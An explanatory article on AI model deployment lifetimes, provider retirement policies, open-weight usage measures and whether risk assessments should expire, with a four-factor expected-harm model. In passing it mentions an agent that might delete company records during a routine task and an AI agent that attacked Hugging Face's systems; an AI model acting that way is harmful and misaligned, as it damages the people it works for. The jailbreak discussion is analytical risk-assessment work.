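# How long AI models stay in use after release, and whether their risk assessments should expire

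## What is a frozen model, and what does its risk assessment claim?

A frozen model is an AI model whose weights no longer change. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Developers usually stop adjusting the weights before they release a model, and people then use it for months or years. Over that time, the software around the model improves, new users arrive, attackers learn which methods work, and defenders block some of them. Developers and regulators meanwhile rely on a risk assessment, which is a reasoned judgement, made at a given date, of how likely the model is to cause or enable serious harm.

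Whether a provider can withdraw a model depends on where its weights are. An API model runs on its provider's computers, and customers' programs send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). The provider can restrict the model or switch it off. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models mostly work this way. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release.

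Customers who build software on an API model want its behavior to stay the same, so providers offer snapshots, which are fixed versions that a customer can name in code. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` alongside the alias `gpt-5`, which OpenAI can switch to a different snapshot. Anthropic also used dated snapshots and aliases until its Claude 4.6 generation. Since then, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, even an undated name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` refers to a single fixed snapshot, and an updated version gets a new name. By contrast, OpenAI's `chat-latest` refers to whatever model ChatGPT's subscribers currently have, and OpenAI's *Changelog* for November 24, 2026 records an update to it. A test of `chat-latest` therefore covers only the weights behind that name on the day of the test.

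Deprecation is the announcement that a model will go out of service on a stated date. Retirement, which OpenAI calls shutdown, is the date the model stops answering requests. OpenAI deprecated GPT-5 on June 11, 2026 and set its shutdown for December 11, so its deployment lifetime, the time from release to retirement, is about sixteen months. Even after a shutdown date, OpenAI may still arrange dedicated capacity for some customers, and Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns that some partner-run cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for Claude.

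Most people use a model through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on AI coding agents, describes a series of increasingly capable scaffolds for one unchanged model. With the first, the model has no tools. With the next it can run tests on its code, then it can also search for existing code, and with the last it can write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds. Most models also come with safeguards, which are measures to stop a capable model from being used for harm. Training can build refusals into the weights, while filters, monitoring and access limits are separate from them. A model together with all this surrounding software is usually called an AI system.

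### What stays fixed

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A separate piece of software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

P(answer | input) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × P(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

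Freezing the weights fixes every term on the right-hand side. Given the same input and the same method of picking tokens, a frozen model is as likely to produce a particular answer two years after release as on the first day, so some of the evidence from release remains useful. Two runs can still give different answers because tokens are usually picked partly at random.

A frozen model's weaknesses are fixed along with its weights. If a certain wording gets past the refusals the model was trained to give, it will keep working until someone adds a filter outside the model or releases new weights.

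Everything except the model's weights can change. Users write new prompts, and scaffolds feed the model search results and documents that did not exist when it was released. A program that used to display the model's output may now execute it. Anthropic says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful content) and the sampling logic around a Claude model can all change while its name and weights stay the same, occasionally with small differences in behaviour. OpenAI describes a larger example in *Introducing GPT-5*. A router in ChatGPT decides whether a question goes to a fast model or to one that reasons for longer, and OpenAI continuously trains it on signals such as users switching models. Even if both models are frozen, the same question could go to a different one a few months later. Users, attackers and defences also change, and no provider controls them.

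Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, which is called fine-tuning. The altered copy has new weights and is strictly a different model, while the original file stays the same. But an assessment of the original would miss much of the danger if it ignored the copies people are likely to make. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning.

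### A claim with a date on it

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A model's weights alone don't determine either. The same model poses a different risk behind a monitored service with a few hundred vetted customers than on a public website, and a working piece of malicious code does less damage to a company that has patched its software. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, therefore treat the whole system, including its tools, scaffolding and interfaces, as the object of assessment. Tse and colleagues observe that a changed deployment environment can alter a model's risk significantly while its capabilities stay the same. They add that the same capability can pose an acceptable or unacceptable risk, depending on how well society can absorb the harm when the model is released.

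A risk assessment also depends on when the model was tested. Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation, but they can only use the tools and tricks they know about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's description of preparing a model for testing to account for "the tools and scaffolding in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use, where "current" means at the time of the test. The developer typically repeats its evaluations as a model nears or completes training.

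Evidence about safeguards also reflects when it was collected. Some developers and researchers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) presents one for an AI assistant and acknowledges that safeguards may become more or less effective after deployment as the number of adversaries grows. A week of attacks by a hired team is weak evidence of what thousands of people will find in a year.

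A release assessment claims, roughly, that expected harm stays below a certain level given the model's weights, its safeguards, the tools currently available, the people now likely to attempt misuse and the defences now in place. Companies differ in how much of this they state explicitly. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of cyberattack capability at which developers promise stronger precautions. OpenAI's "High" level describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm to expect, so a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. A finding that a model cannot do something goes out of date when better tools or better elicitation appear. A finding that it will cause little harm can also go out of date because more people try to misuse it, a safeguard fails or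 defences weaken.

### Four factors

A simple product keeps the parts of the claim apart:

**Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that the model, with the tools then available, is capable enough × chance that safeguards fail × harm per success, given the defences of the day**

Attempts are the times someone tries to use the model for a particular kind of harm. The capability term is the share of attempts in which the model and its tools could succeed if nothing stopped them. The safeguard term is the share of these feasible attempts that the safeguards fail to stop. Because the safeguard term covers only feasible attempts, the two shares can be multiplied without assuming they are independent. Harm per success is the average damage, measured in money, lives or another suitable unit. Each way of causing harm has its own product of these four terms, and the total is the sum of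 those products.

A model can cause harm without an attacker. For example, an AI agent with access to a company's records might delete them during a routine task. In such cases, "attempts" become "opportunities", meaning occasions on which the model could do the damage. The capability term must then also cover whether the model takes the harmful step, since an agent that could delete the records will usually not do so.

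Risk researchers often multiply factors in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, an established cybersecurity method that combines the frequency of threats, the vulnerability of the target and the size of the loss. They caution that such frameworks assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and so cannot account for rapid changes in what AI can do. Anterola and colleagues multiply the yearly number of attack attempts "or opportunities" by the probability of success and by the harm per success. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the volume of attacks into the number of actors and the attempts each makes per year, and express the result as expected annual economic damage. The four-factor version keeps the volume of attacks as a single factor and splits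 the probability of success in two, because different events change each part. A better scaffold makes the model more capable, while a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safeguards) makes the safeguards more likely to fail.

Murray and colleagues applied their model to nine kinds of cyberattack. They asked human experts, and language models simulating experts, how AI would change each factor. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase in risk, in proportions that varied by scenario. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, which are estimates, but the results suggest that an assessment of capability alone would leave out a good part of the risk.

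The product counts all the harm people do with a model, including harm they would have done with something else. Marginal risk is the harm the model adds beyond what other available models and tools already allow. To isolate the added harm, Anterola and colleagues calculate each product with and without AI and take the difference.

Nobody can estimate the four factors with much confidence. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber values as illustrative, and Tse and colleagues prefer to judge deployment environment, threat source, capability and societal resilience together rather than use a formula. Multiplying the factors is more useful for comparing one model at two dates, because any factor that hasn't changed cancels out.

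This comparison uses invented numbers. At release, people make 100 attempts a year to misuse a model for some crime. The model and its tools are good enough in 2% of those attempts, and safeguards fail in a tenth of that 2%. Later, the model has more users, a better scaffold is available, and attackers have shared a few jailbreaks.

| | At release | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 500 | × 5 |
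| Chance that the model is capable enough | 0.02 | 0.05 | × 2.5 |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.2 | × 2 |
| **Successes per year** | **0.2** | **5** | **× 25** |
| Harm per success, with better defences | 1 | 0.5 | × 0.5 |
| **Expected harm per year** | **0.2** | **2.5** | **× 12.5** |

With the same weights, the crime goes from one success every five years to five a year, a 25-fold increase. If better defences halve the harm per success, the expected harm is still 12.5 times what it was. To cancel the increase, defences would have to cut the harm per success to a twenty-fifth. No single change in the table is larger than fivefold, and the assessment made at release could have been free of mistakes. If the developer had promised to keep the crime below one success a year, it would have met that commitment at release but not later.

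The product can also fall. If most of the criminals moved to a newer model, leaving only 10 attempts a year on the old one, the later values for capability and safeguards would give 10 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 successes a year, half the rate at release.

According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, the triggers for reassessment under the leading developers' safety frameworks are mostly training events, such as a finished post-training run or a jump in the computing power used to train the model. These events stop once a model's training is over, so the developer of a frozen model has few prompts to reassess it.

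A risk assessment describes a model under the conditions at the time it was assessed, but people keep using the model after those conditions change. Should the assessment expire after a set time, should developers repeat it on a schedule, or should it stand until a specific change occurs?

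## How long do companies keep serving a model?

Companies usually keep an API model in service for one to two and a half years, so a release assessment that isn't repeated has to stay valid for that long. Most of the dates for the twenty models in the table come from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's own sites. The Google dates for November and December 2026 come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of Google's changelog.

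For Claude and GPT models, the table counts lifetimes from the date in the snapshot's name, which can fall a few days or weeks before the release, so some lifetimes are slightly too long. For example, Claude 3 Haiku's snapshot is dated March 7, 2024, while AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives March 13 as its launch date on Amazon's cloud.

| Model | Release or snapshot | Notice | Retirement | Months served |
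|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Claude Opus 3 | Feb 29, 2024 | Jun 30, 2025 | Jan 5, 2026 | 22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 7, 2024 | Feb 19, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Feb 19, 2025 | Oct 28, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 14, 2025 | Apr 14, 2026 | Jun 15, 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 5, 2025 | Jun 5, 2026 | Aug 5, 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 29, 2025 | Sep 30, 2026 | Nov 30, 2026 | 14 |
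| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 1, 2025 | Nov 23, 2026 | Jan 22, 2027 (scheduled) | 15 |
| **OpenAI** | | | | |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 snapshot) | Jun 13, 2023 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | Aug 6, 2024 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 (scheduled) | 29 |
| o1 | Dec 17, 2024 | Apr 22, 2026 | Oct 23, 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 14, 2025 | Oct 14, 2026 | Jan 14, 2027 (scheduled) | 21 |
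| o3 | Apr 16, 2025 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 7, 2025 | Jun 11, 2026 | Dec 11, 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 13, 2025 | Oct 1, 2026 | Apr 1, 2027 (scheduled) | 17 |
| **Google** | | | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (second version) | Sep 24, 2024 | Not listed | Sep 24, 2025 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Feb 5, 2025 | Feb 18, 2026 | Jun 1, 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 17, 2025 | Nov 2, 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 | 17 |
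| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Aug 13, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | Oct 8, 2026 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 13, 2026 | Dec 1, 2026 | Dec 15, 2026 (scheduled) | 2 |

Seven of the twenty retirements had not yet happened as of December 5, 2026. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a trade-site article based on a November 26 check of the companies' pages, still listed the January dates for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5. But companies sometimes change scheduled dates. In May 2025, Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed February 5, 2026, as the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash; Google later extended it by four months. OpenAI announced in June 2023 that it would retire the first GPT-4 snapshot no earlier than June 2024, then kept it until March 2026.

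### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

OpenAI's newer models are being retired sooner after release. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 lasted 40 months, and the 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o will have lasted 26 to 29. GPT-4.1 and o3, both from April 2025, are due to last 21 and 20 months, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are due to last 16 and 17. The GPT-4 and GPT-4o snapshots may have been unusually long-lived, though. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list, which goes back to 2022, shows that the first two dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo lasted only 18 and 15 months.

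Anthropic's model lifetimes fell at first and then levelled off. Its Claude 3 models, released in early 2024, lasted 17 to 25 months. All the later models it has retired lasted 12 to 16 months, and the two most recent, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, are near the middle of that range.

Google served its main models from Gemini 1.0 to 2.5 for between 12 and 17 months, and the later ones lasted longest. In October 2026, Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash after less than five months and Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks. Google will serve Gemini 4 Argon, which it introduced that month as its most capable model for complex coding and science, for nine weeks.

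These very short lifetimes may not be typical, because a model released in mid-2026 can appear in a list of retired models only if it retired quickly, and most models released around then are still running. The evidence for a decline at OpenAI is stronger, because almost every text model it released before December 2025 now has an end date. As of mid-November 2026, OpenAI had announced no end date for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. With six months' notice, that model will last at least 17 months, so the decline may have stopped at OpenAI too.

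For a main model from any of the three companies, then, a year to a year and a half is now normal.

### What notice do providers promise?

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. For each model in full service, it also publishes the earliest date it might retire the model, such as "not sooner than November 9, 2027" for Claude Fable 5.2. These dates fall a year after release, so they set a minimum lifetime. Anthropic sometimes retires models as soon as they reach that minimum, as it did with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, exactly a year after their snapshot dates. Other models stay in use longer, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which became eligible for retirement on October 15, 2026 and was still active in early December.

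In practice, Anthropic's notice periods have shrunk to the minimum. Users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 had about six months to move to another model. For every model that Anthropic has deprecated since December 2025 and given a retirement date, users had 60 to 62 days. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview in June 2026 but had still not set a retirement date six months later.

OpenAI sets no minimum lifetime, only minimum notice, and the amount depends on the class of model:

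- Generally available models, meaning those past the preview stage, get at least six months.
- Specialized variants, such as versions for coding or deep research, get at least three months, as do image-generation models.
- Preview models can go with as little as two weeks' notice.

All of this applies "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline".

Google sells Gemini through its cloud business and through a separate Gemini API. On Google Cloud, it announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access a month before that date. Some models also have a "not before" date. Notice periods in the Gemini API have varied far more. Users of Gemini 2.0 Flash had 103 days, users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had 29, and users of Gemini 3.7 Flash had none, because Google announced the replacement on the day it took effect. On September 18, 2026, Google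 described the 2.5 models as not deprecated and available "until further notice", then gave notice for 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about six weeks later.

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, so the customer finds out at once. Google now often sends the requests to a newer model instead. Since December 1, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, at that model's prices. A customer's program may keep running, but their tests of the old model no longer apply, as happens when OpenAI updates `chat-latest`.

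The big cloud companies that resell other developers' models tend to promise more. Microsoft keeps generally available versions of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud for at least 12 months. After that, it closes them to new customers but lets existing customers use them for another six months.

Amazon's Bedrock service has two sets of rules, depending on when a model launched. For models launched before September 7, 2026, AWS promises in *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* at least 12 months on the service, the last six of which are a notice period called Legacy. New customers cannot start using a Legacy model, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it, and the developer may raise the price for the final months. For later launches, each model's own page gives its earliest end date, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets the notice period at either six months or 45 days. Most models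 get six months. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is an exception and follows OpenAI's own terms.

### Why did GPT-4o get only three months?

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions from the API on January 14. Because all four are generally available models, OpenAI's rules should have given users until at least mid-April. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the mismatch within a week and noted that the announcement gives no reason. On October 30, a developer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice", but nobody had replied by mid-November.

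OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice in some cases, but none of them clearly applies here. OpenAI has cited no safety or compliance concern, and three more months of service would be a slow response to an urgent one. The four models don't look like specialized variants either. OpenAI gave six months' notice for the original GPT-4o snapshot in April and for GPT-5.1 on October 1, two weeks before the disputed announcement.

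A change of policy doesn't explain it either. OpenAI added image-generation models to the three-month class between August and November 2026, and it then gave `gpt-image-2` three months, but it made no such change for general text models. Its text-to-speech models, which the policy doesn't mention by name, also got about three months in October.

OpenAI probably departed from its own rule without explaining why. AWS has done something similar. It promises six months in the Legacy stage, but according to its own table, Claude 3 Haiku spent only 31 to 43 days there in a few regions. Published notice periods are a fair guide to what a provider will normally do, but a safety plan shouldn't depend on providers following them exactly.

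### One model, several end dates

Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on April 20, 2026, but only on the platforms it operates. Amazon kept serving it on Bedrock until September 10 in most regions. It set an end date of November 13 for Seoul, Mumbai, Singapore, Zurich and São Paulo, and November 27 for Canada. Canadian customers could therefore use the model for about 32 months after launch, seven months longer than Anthropic's own customers. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30, 2026, and Amazon plans to keep serving it until April 2027.

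Resellers can also stop serving a model before its developer does. T-Systems, a German IT company that offers models from several developers, lists November 30, 2026 as the end date for both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 in *Scheduled for Retirement*. That is more than six months before the earliest dates on which Anthropic might retire them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was to drop GPT-4.1 on June 1, 2026. OpenAI will serve the model in its API for seven months after that date.

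OpenAI also runs ChatGPT and the API on different schedules. In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT on February 13, without changing the API. It had already withdrawn GPT-4o once and brought it back after users objected. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom chatbots within ChatGPT until April 3. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026 but is due to stay in the API for more than a year after that.

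A company can also remove a model from its API first. OpenAI removed the GPT-4.5 preview from its API in July 2025 and told VentureBeat that it had no plans to take the model away from ChatGPT subscribers.

These differences affect risk because when a model leaves ChatGPT, a large number of casual users lose it on the same day, while developers who have built tools around it can keep using it. In the four-factor product, the number of attempts may fall sharply while the chance that the model is capable enough stays the same or rises.

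Models that customers have fine-tuned can stay in use even longer. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but let customers keep using models they had fine-tuned from it. It scheduled those to shut down in October 2026, 40 months after the base model's release. OpenAI has since changed the rule, and fine-tuned models now shut down when their base model does.

Some models may also stay in use privately after they are retired. OpenAI may arrange dedicated capacity, and AWS allows customers to make private arrangements with a model's developer after the model's end date on Bedrock. A published retirement date is therefore good evidence that the general public has lost access, but weaker evidence that nobody is running the model.

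### Why do companies retire models?

Providers give mostly commercial and practical reasons for retiring models. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. A model has to be loaded onto expensive chips to answer anything, so an old model with few users occupies chips that a popular one could use. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it closed the Gemini 2.5 models to anyone not already using them, saying it wanted enough capacity for both existing users and new applications.

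OpenAI has given different reasons for withdrawing models. In September 2025 it said the models it was withdrawing had "declining usage". The following April it emailed developers a much longer list, saying it wanted to improve reliability and make it simpler to choose a model. A user copied the email into *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, where several developers rejected this reasoning. One objected that people had relied on these models for years and that removing them would make their products less reliable. Another planned to switch to stable models from Mistral, Chinese developers or open-source projects rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again. That is only one person's reaction, but if many customers did the same, retiring an API model would move some of its users to models that nobody can withdraw.

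Anthropic and OpenAI both introduce their lists by explaining that they retire older models as "safer and more capable" ones launch, but in those lists neither company gives a new finding about a particular model's risk as the reason for retiring it. Safety concerns could still have contributed to some retirements, and OpenAI's exception for faster withdrawal shows that it has at least planned for that possibility.

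### Is any schedule tied to a risk assessment?

None of the published schedules from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Amazon depends on the age of a model's risk assessment. Anthropic's one-year minimum and the 12-month minimums on Azure and Bedrock start at release. OpenAI counts its notice period back from the shutdown date. Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date when a newer stable model arrives. No provider commits to withdrawing or restricting a model because a certain time has passed since anyone last tested it for dangerous capabilities.

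Azure's rule comes closest to an expiry date. It lets existing customers use a model for 12 months after it becomes generally available, and then for six more. But a new risk assessment in month 17 would not extend that period.

Most promises about how long a model will stay available are minimums, meant to reassure customers who fear losing it too soon. The provider commits to serving the model for a year, or for six months after announcing its retirement, regardless of how its risk changes. OpenAI's policy makes an explicit exception for safety. Anthropic's page of retirement dates includes no such exception, but it doesn't prevent the company from adding safeguards to a model or limiting who can use it.

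Retirement limits how old an API model's assessment can get, but only loosely. If assessments expired after six months, GPT-5 would have needed two renewals during its 16 months of service, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o would have needed four.

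## How long do models with public weights stay in use?

An open-weight model has no retirement date, because anyone who has a copy can keep running it on a suitable computer. The developer can't see this use, so researchers estimate it indirectly from downloads, new models built on old ones, traffic at hosting services and citations in scientific papers. Citations suggest that use of a typical open language model from 2022 or 2023 peaked within about two years of release and then fell, but downloads suggest that some older models, mostly small ones, still get heavy traffic after four years or more.

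Different measures can give very different answers for the same model. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and few open models in the year after, so the Llama family is a good test of how long people keep using older weights. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models, including Llama, using three kinds of data.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses or distorts | Result for Llama |
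|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights | Automatic requests inflate it, and local copies escape it | 476 million in total by March 2026, up 152 million in six months |
| Derivatives | New models on Hugging Face whose makers name an older model as the base | Many derivatives have hardly any users, and some makers don't name the base | 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, down from 44% in August 2024 |
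| Hosted share | Text processed by open models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts | Covers one service, and only the ten most-used open models each month | Zero by August 2025, down from 37.4% in January 2025 |

Llama gained about 25 million downloads a month between September 2025 and March 2026, when even the Llama 4 models were at least five months old. Its share on OpenRouter had already reached zero by then. But OpenRouter supplied figures only for each month's top ten, so zero means that no Llama model made the list. People may still have been using several of them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) considered using OpenRouter data in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, their study of open models, but decided against it because they found its range of models and users too limited and its figures skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

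Even so, Llama went from more than a third of that traffic to outside the top ten in seven months. People who use a model through a hosting service can often switch by changing the model name in their code, and many do so quickly. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% of the traffic by January. Developers whose training data and tools are set up for Llama have more to redo, which may be why about a tenth of new derivatives still started from Llama in early 2026.

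### What do download counts measure?

Software makes many of the requests that Hugging Face counts as downloads. Longpre and colleagues analysed the site's download history from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that models from before 2023 had a disproportionate number of downloads. They attribute this to outdated software that keeps loading the same models without any meaningful use. They give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Its automatic tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model, and each test can add to the count.

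Downloads of 2026's most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, are probably mostly automatic too. This small model turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can compare their meanings. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own summer report, reports 1.55 billion downloads of the model in seven months. That is about seven million a day, on a site that had 13 million users in 2025 by its own count (Hugging Face, 2026).

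An automatic download can still be a sign of real use. A company's server might fetch a model every time it starts and then use it all day. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, reads the same summer report as evidence that downloads are concentrated among older models because companies have built them into working products. Longpre and colleagues attribute most of the older models' downloads to idle software. Both are probably right about some models, but a download count alone can't show whether a model was used after it was downloaded.

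Download counts also leave out a lot of use. A company can download the weights once and then run them on thousands of machines for years. Lambert and Brand add that cloud services may keep their own copies, and that other sites, such as ModelScope, also distribute open models. The AI Wire mentions a case of private use at Hugging Face itself. After an AI agent attacked the company's systems, its staff analysed the attack code with a compressed version of the open model GLM-5.2 on their own infrastructure. Download counts wouldn't show how much the staff used that copy.

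Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day to limit the effect of automatic traffic. For some results, they also exclude downloads made more than a year after the model's creation. This helps to show which new models are popular, but it also removes all genuine downloads of older models, so the filtered figures can't show whether people keep using a model into its second year.

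Download totals vary with the counting method. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, while Lambert and Brand count 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026. Lambert and Brand remove unusual spikes from the data before mid-July 2025, which may explain part of the difference.

### Are the old models at the top of the rankings still in use?

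Several models from 2023 and 2024 still rank near the top by total downloads. Lambert and Brand list the most downloaded models in each size class as of May 23, 2026. Among models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 came first, with 152.4 million downloads. A version of Mistral 7B from 2023 was fifth with 58.7 million, and Llama 2 7B, also from 2023, was ninth with 31.2 million.

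These totals are cumulative, so they can only go up. If everyone had stopped using Llama 2 in 2024, it would still have kept its place in the ranking until newer models overtook it. The ranking is good evidence that these models were once very popular, but only weak evidence that people still use them.

Lambert and Brand correct for this head start with a measure that compares models at the same age:

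Relative adoption = a model's downloads *t* days after release ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of its size at the same age

A week after its release, MiniMax M2.1 had 4.16 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its class, but by day 90 it had only 0.78 times as many. For OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the same ratio was 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after 180 days. Two large models of similar size can therefore stay popular for very different lengths of time, although half a year is too short to show how long either will stay in use.

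Hugging Face's summer report ranks models by their downloads during 2026. According to The AI Wire, no model published in 2026 reached the top 25, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. By this measure, many downloads are of models about four years old.

Some of those models may be even older. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the earliest creation date the site can show is March 2, 2022, when it began storing them. A Hugging Face dataset from July 2026 has the same starting point for creation dates, but it includes repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) that nobody had changed since December 2020, so they must have existed before 2022. Google's BERT was on the site in 2019, but its creation date would make it look like a 2022 model. "2022" in the summer report probably means "2022 or earlier".

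Risk assessors are rarely worried about the oldest and most downloaded models. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history, and those above 100 billion for 1%. A model that compares sentences for a search engine could stay in use for a decade without helping anyone write malicious code. Among models above 250 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, lead Lambert and Brand's list, which again counts cumulative downloads.

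### How long do scientists keep using a model?

Scientific papers allow a more direct estimate of lifespan, because they are dated and their authors often name the model they used. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models, open and closed, released between 2019 and 2023. It used 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025.

Many papers cite a model without using it, so Trišović had GPT-4.1-mini read the sentences around each citation. A paper counted only if its authors used the model to produce a result, for example by classifying documents with it or fine-tuning it for an experiment. Using it for help with writing didn't count. This left 22,504 papers, which Trišović weighted to represent the wider literature.

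Trišović defines a model's lifespan as how long its use stays at or above half its peak. If a model reaches half its peak one year after release and drops below that level four years after release, its lifespan is three years. Yearly counts are noisy, so Trišović fits a parabola to each model's counts and reads the peak and lifespan from the curve. This worked for 57 of the models.

Use typically rose, peaked and then fell, and the peak came sooner for newer models:

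| Release year | Average time to peak use |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years |
| 2020 | 3.4 years |
| 2021 | 2.9 years |
| 2022 | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 1.5 years |

Each later release year went with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. A 23% reduction leaves 77% of the lifespan, and the reductions compound. For models released three years apart, that gives

0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.77³ ≈ 0.46

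so the newer model's lifespan is less than half the older one's. The time to peak shrinks even faster, to 0.73³ ≈ 0.39 of its earlier length.

The study's average curves also give a rough estimate of lifespan in years. If use follows 1 − *k*(*t* − *t\**)², where *t\** is the time of the peak and *k* measures how sharply the curve bends, then use is at half its peak when *k*(*t* − *t\**)² = 0.5. The lifespan is therefore 2√(0.5/*k*). Trišović's value of *k* is 0.06 for the 2019 models and 0.45 for the 2023 models, which gives lifespans of about 5.8 and 2.1 years. These figures are approximate because the curves don't peak at exactly 1.

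Two years is longer than companies now serve most of their API models, and it covers only the period of heaviest use. If the risk assessment of a typical 2023 model had expired after six months, it would have lapsed about a year before scientific use of the model peaked.

The evidence that lifespans are shrinking is fairly strong, but the exact rate is less certain. A third of the models with a measurable peak are from 2023 and have only three yearly data points each. A parabola can pass exactly through any three points that aren't in a line, so these models' curves fit perfectly whether or not use follows that shape. When Trišović kept only models with at least four years of data, which leaves out the 2023 models, the yearly reduction in time to peak was about 24% instead of 27%. With at least five years of data, it was 18%. A parabola is also symmetrical, so it can't represent a model that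 becomes popular quickly and then keeps a small group of users for years.

The classifier found only 57.6% of the sentences that described real use in a hand-labelled sample. Trišović argues that this lowers the counts without changing the shape of the curve, since each model is compared with its own peak. That is reasonable if the classifier misses early and late uses equally often. But researchers may describe a familiar model more briefly, or stop citing it once it is a standard part of their tools, which would make an older model's use appear to decline sooner than it did.

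Trišović also leaves out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, because they hadn't peaked yet. Those models could turn out to last the longest, so the lifespans are best read as lower bounds. A lifespan ends when use falls below half of its peak, so a model that peaked at 1,000 papers a year could still be used in 400 a year once its lifespan was over.

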